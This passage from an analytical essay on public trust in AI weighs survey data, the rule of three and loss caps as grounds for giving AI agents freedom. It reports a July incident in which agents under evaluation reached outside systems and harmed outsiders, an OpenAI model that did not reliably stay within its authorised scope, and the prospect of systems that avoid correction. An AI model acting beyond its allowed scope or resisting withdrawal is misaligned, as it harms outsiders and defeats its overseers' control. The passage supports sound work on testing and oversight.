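The questions were not identical. In Pew's survey, 16% said they were not sure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC survey gave one of three answers. Among people who gave Pew a definite answer, 75% said "too quickly" (63 ÷ 84). There is therefore no sign of an increase by October, but the difference in format could hide one.

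Several explanations are possible. Concern was already high before July, and many people may not have heard about the incident. People who already thought AI was advancing too quickly could have become more worried without changing their answers. The surveys were about AI in general, and trust in agents that can act on other computers might still have fallen sharply. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same people about such agents before and after an incident.

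### Whether conditional trust failed

Conditional trust allows for failures as long as people respond by taking back control. OpenAI, for example, required a model to stay within its authorised scope and shelved the planned release because tests showed that the model did not do so reliably.

The July incident fits less well. Companies test a system so that it can fail where failure does little harm, and then decide how much freedom to give it. These agents affected outsiders during the test itself, before OpenAI had withdrawn their access. The rule of three doesn't account for such harm, because it uses a failed trial only to estimate the failure rate. One failure in 1,000 trials raises the upper limit on that rate only from 0.3% to about 0.47%, even though for some systems a single failure is unacceptable.

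People who fear losing control could accept everything in favour of the shelved release and still be unconvinced, because OpenAI could withdraw access in both cases and they fear a system that nobody could withdraw. The record of successful withdrawals is also short. If a company has stopped a system in time on both of two occasions, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives it a 75% chance of doing so on a third, and even that assumes the third system is no better at avoiding correction than the first two.

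Another difficulty is that the developer set the condition, ran the tests and decided what to do about the results. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Someone who distrusts the people reporting a record has little reason to be reassured by it, however long it is. This distrust may help explain why support for independent standards is so high. Independent testers could remove this objection without any change to the system.

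The two events are therefore evidence against a careless form of conditional trust, in which people give a new system the same freedom as the last one because the last one had a good record. This objection doesn't apply to withdrawing freedom when a system fails, as OpenAI did. But the events show that conditions on a system's freedom have to apply to testing as well as release.

### Limiting what one failure can cost

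Since testing can't show that a failure rate is extremely low, the alternative is to make each failure less harmful. Suppose that a company will accept an average loss of at most 1 unit of currency per task, and that *L* is the most an agent could lose in a single failure. After *n* tasks without a failure, the upper limit on the average loss is 3*L* ÷ *n*, so the company needs

*n* ≥ 3 × *L*

| Worst loss from one failure | Tasks needed without a failure |
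|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 30 million |

If the company caps the agent's payments at 1,000, it needs a record only a hundredth as long as it would with a cap of 100,000. It could then raise the cap as the record grew, which resembles Littlewood and Strigini's suggestion of starting with less strict requirements. The fear of human extinction is hard to answer with a record because nobody can name a finite loss for the first column that everyone would accept.

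The company must test separately whether the restriction holds. A barrier that has stopped every earlier agent may not stop a new one. The July agents reached outside systems while under evaluation, so a company can't assume that an agent will stay inside its test environment.
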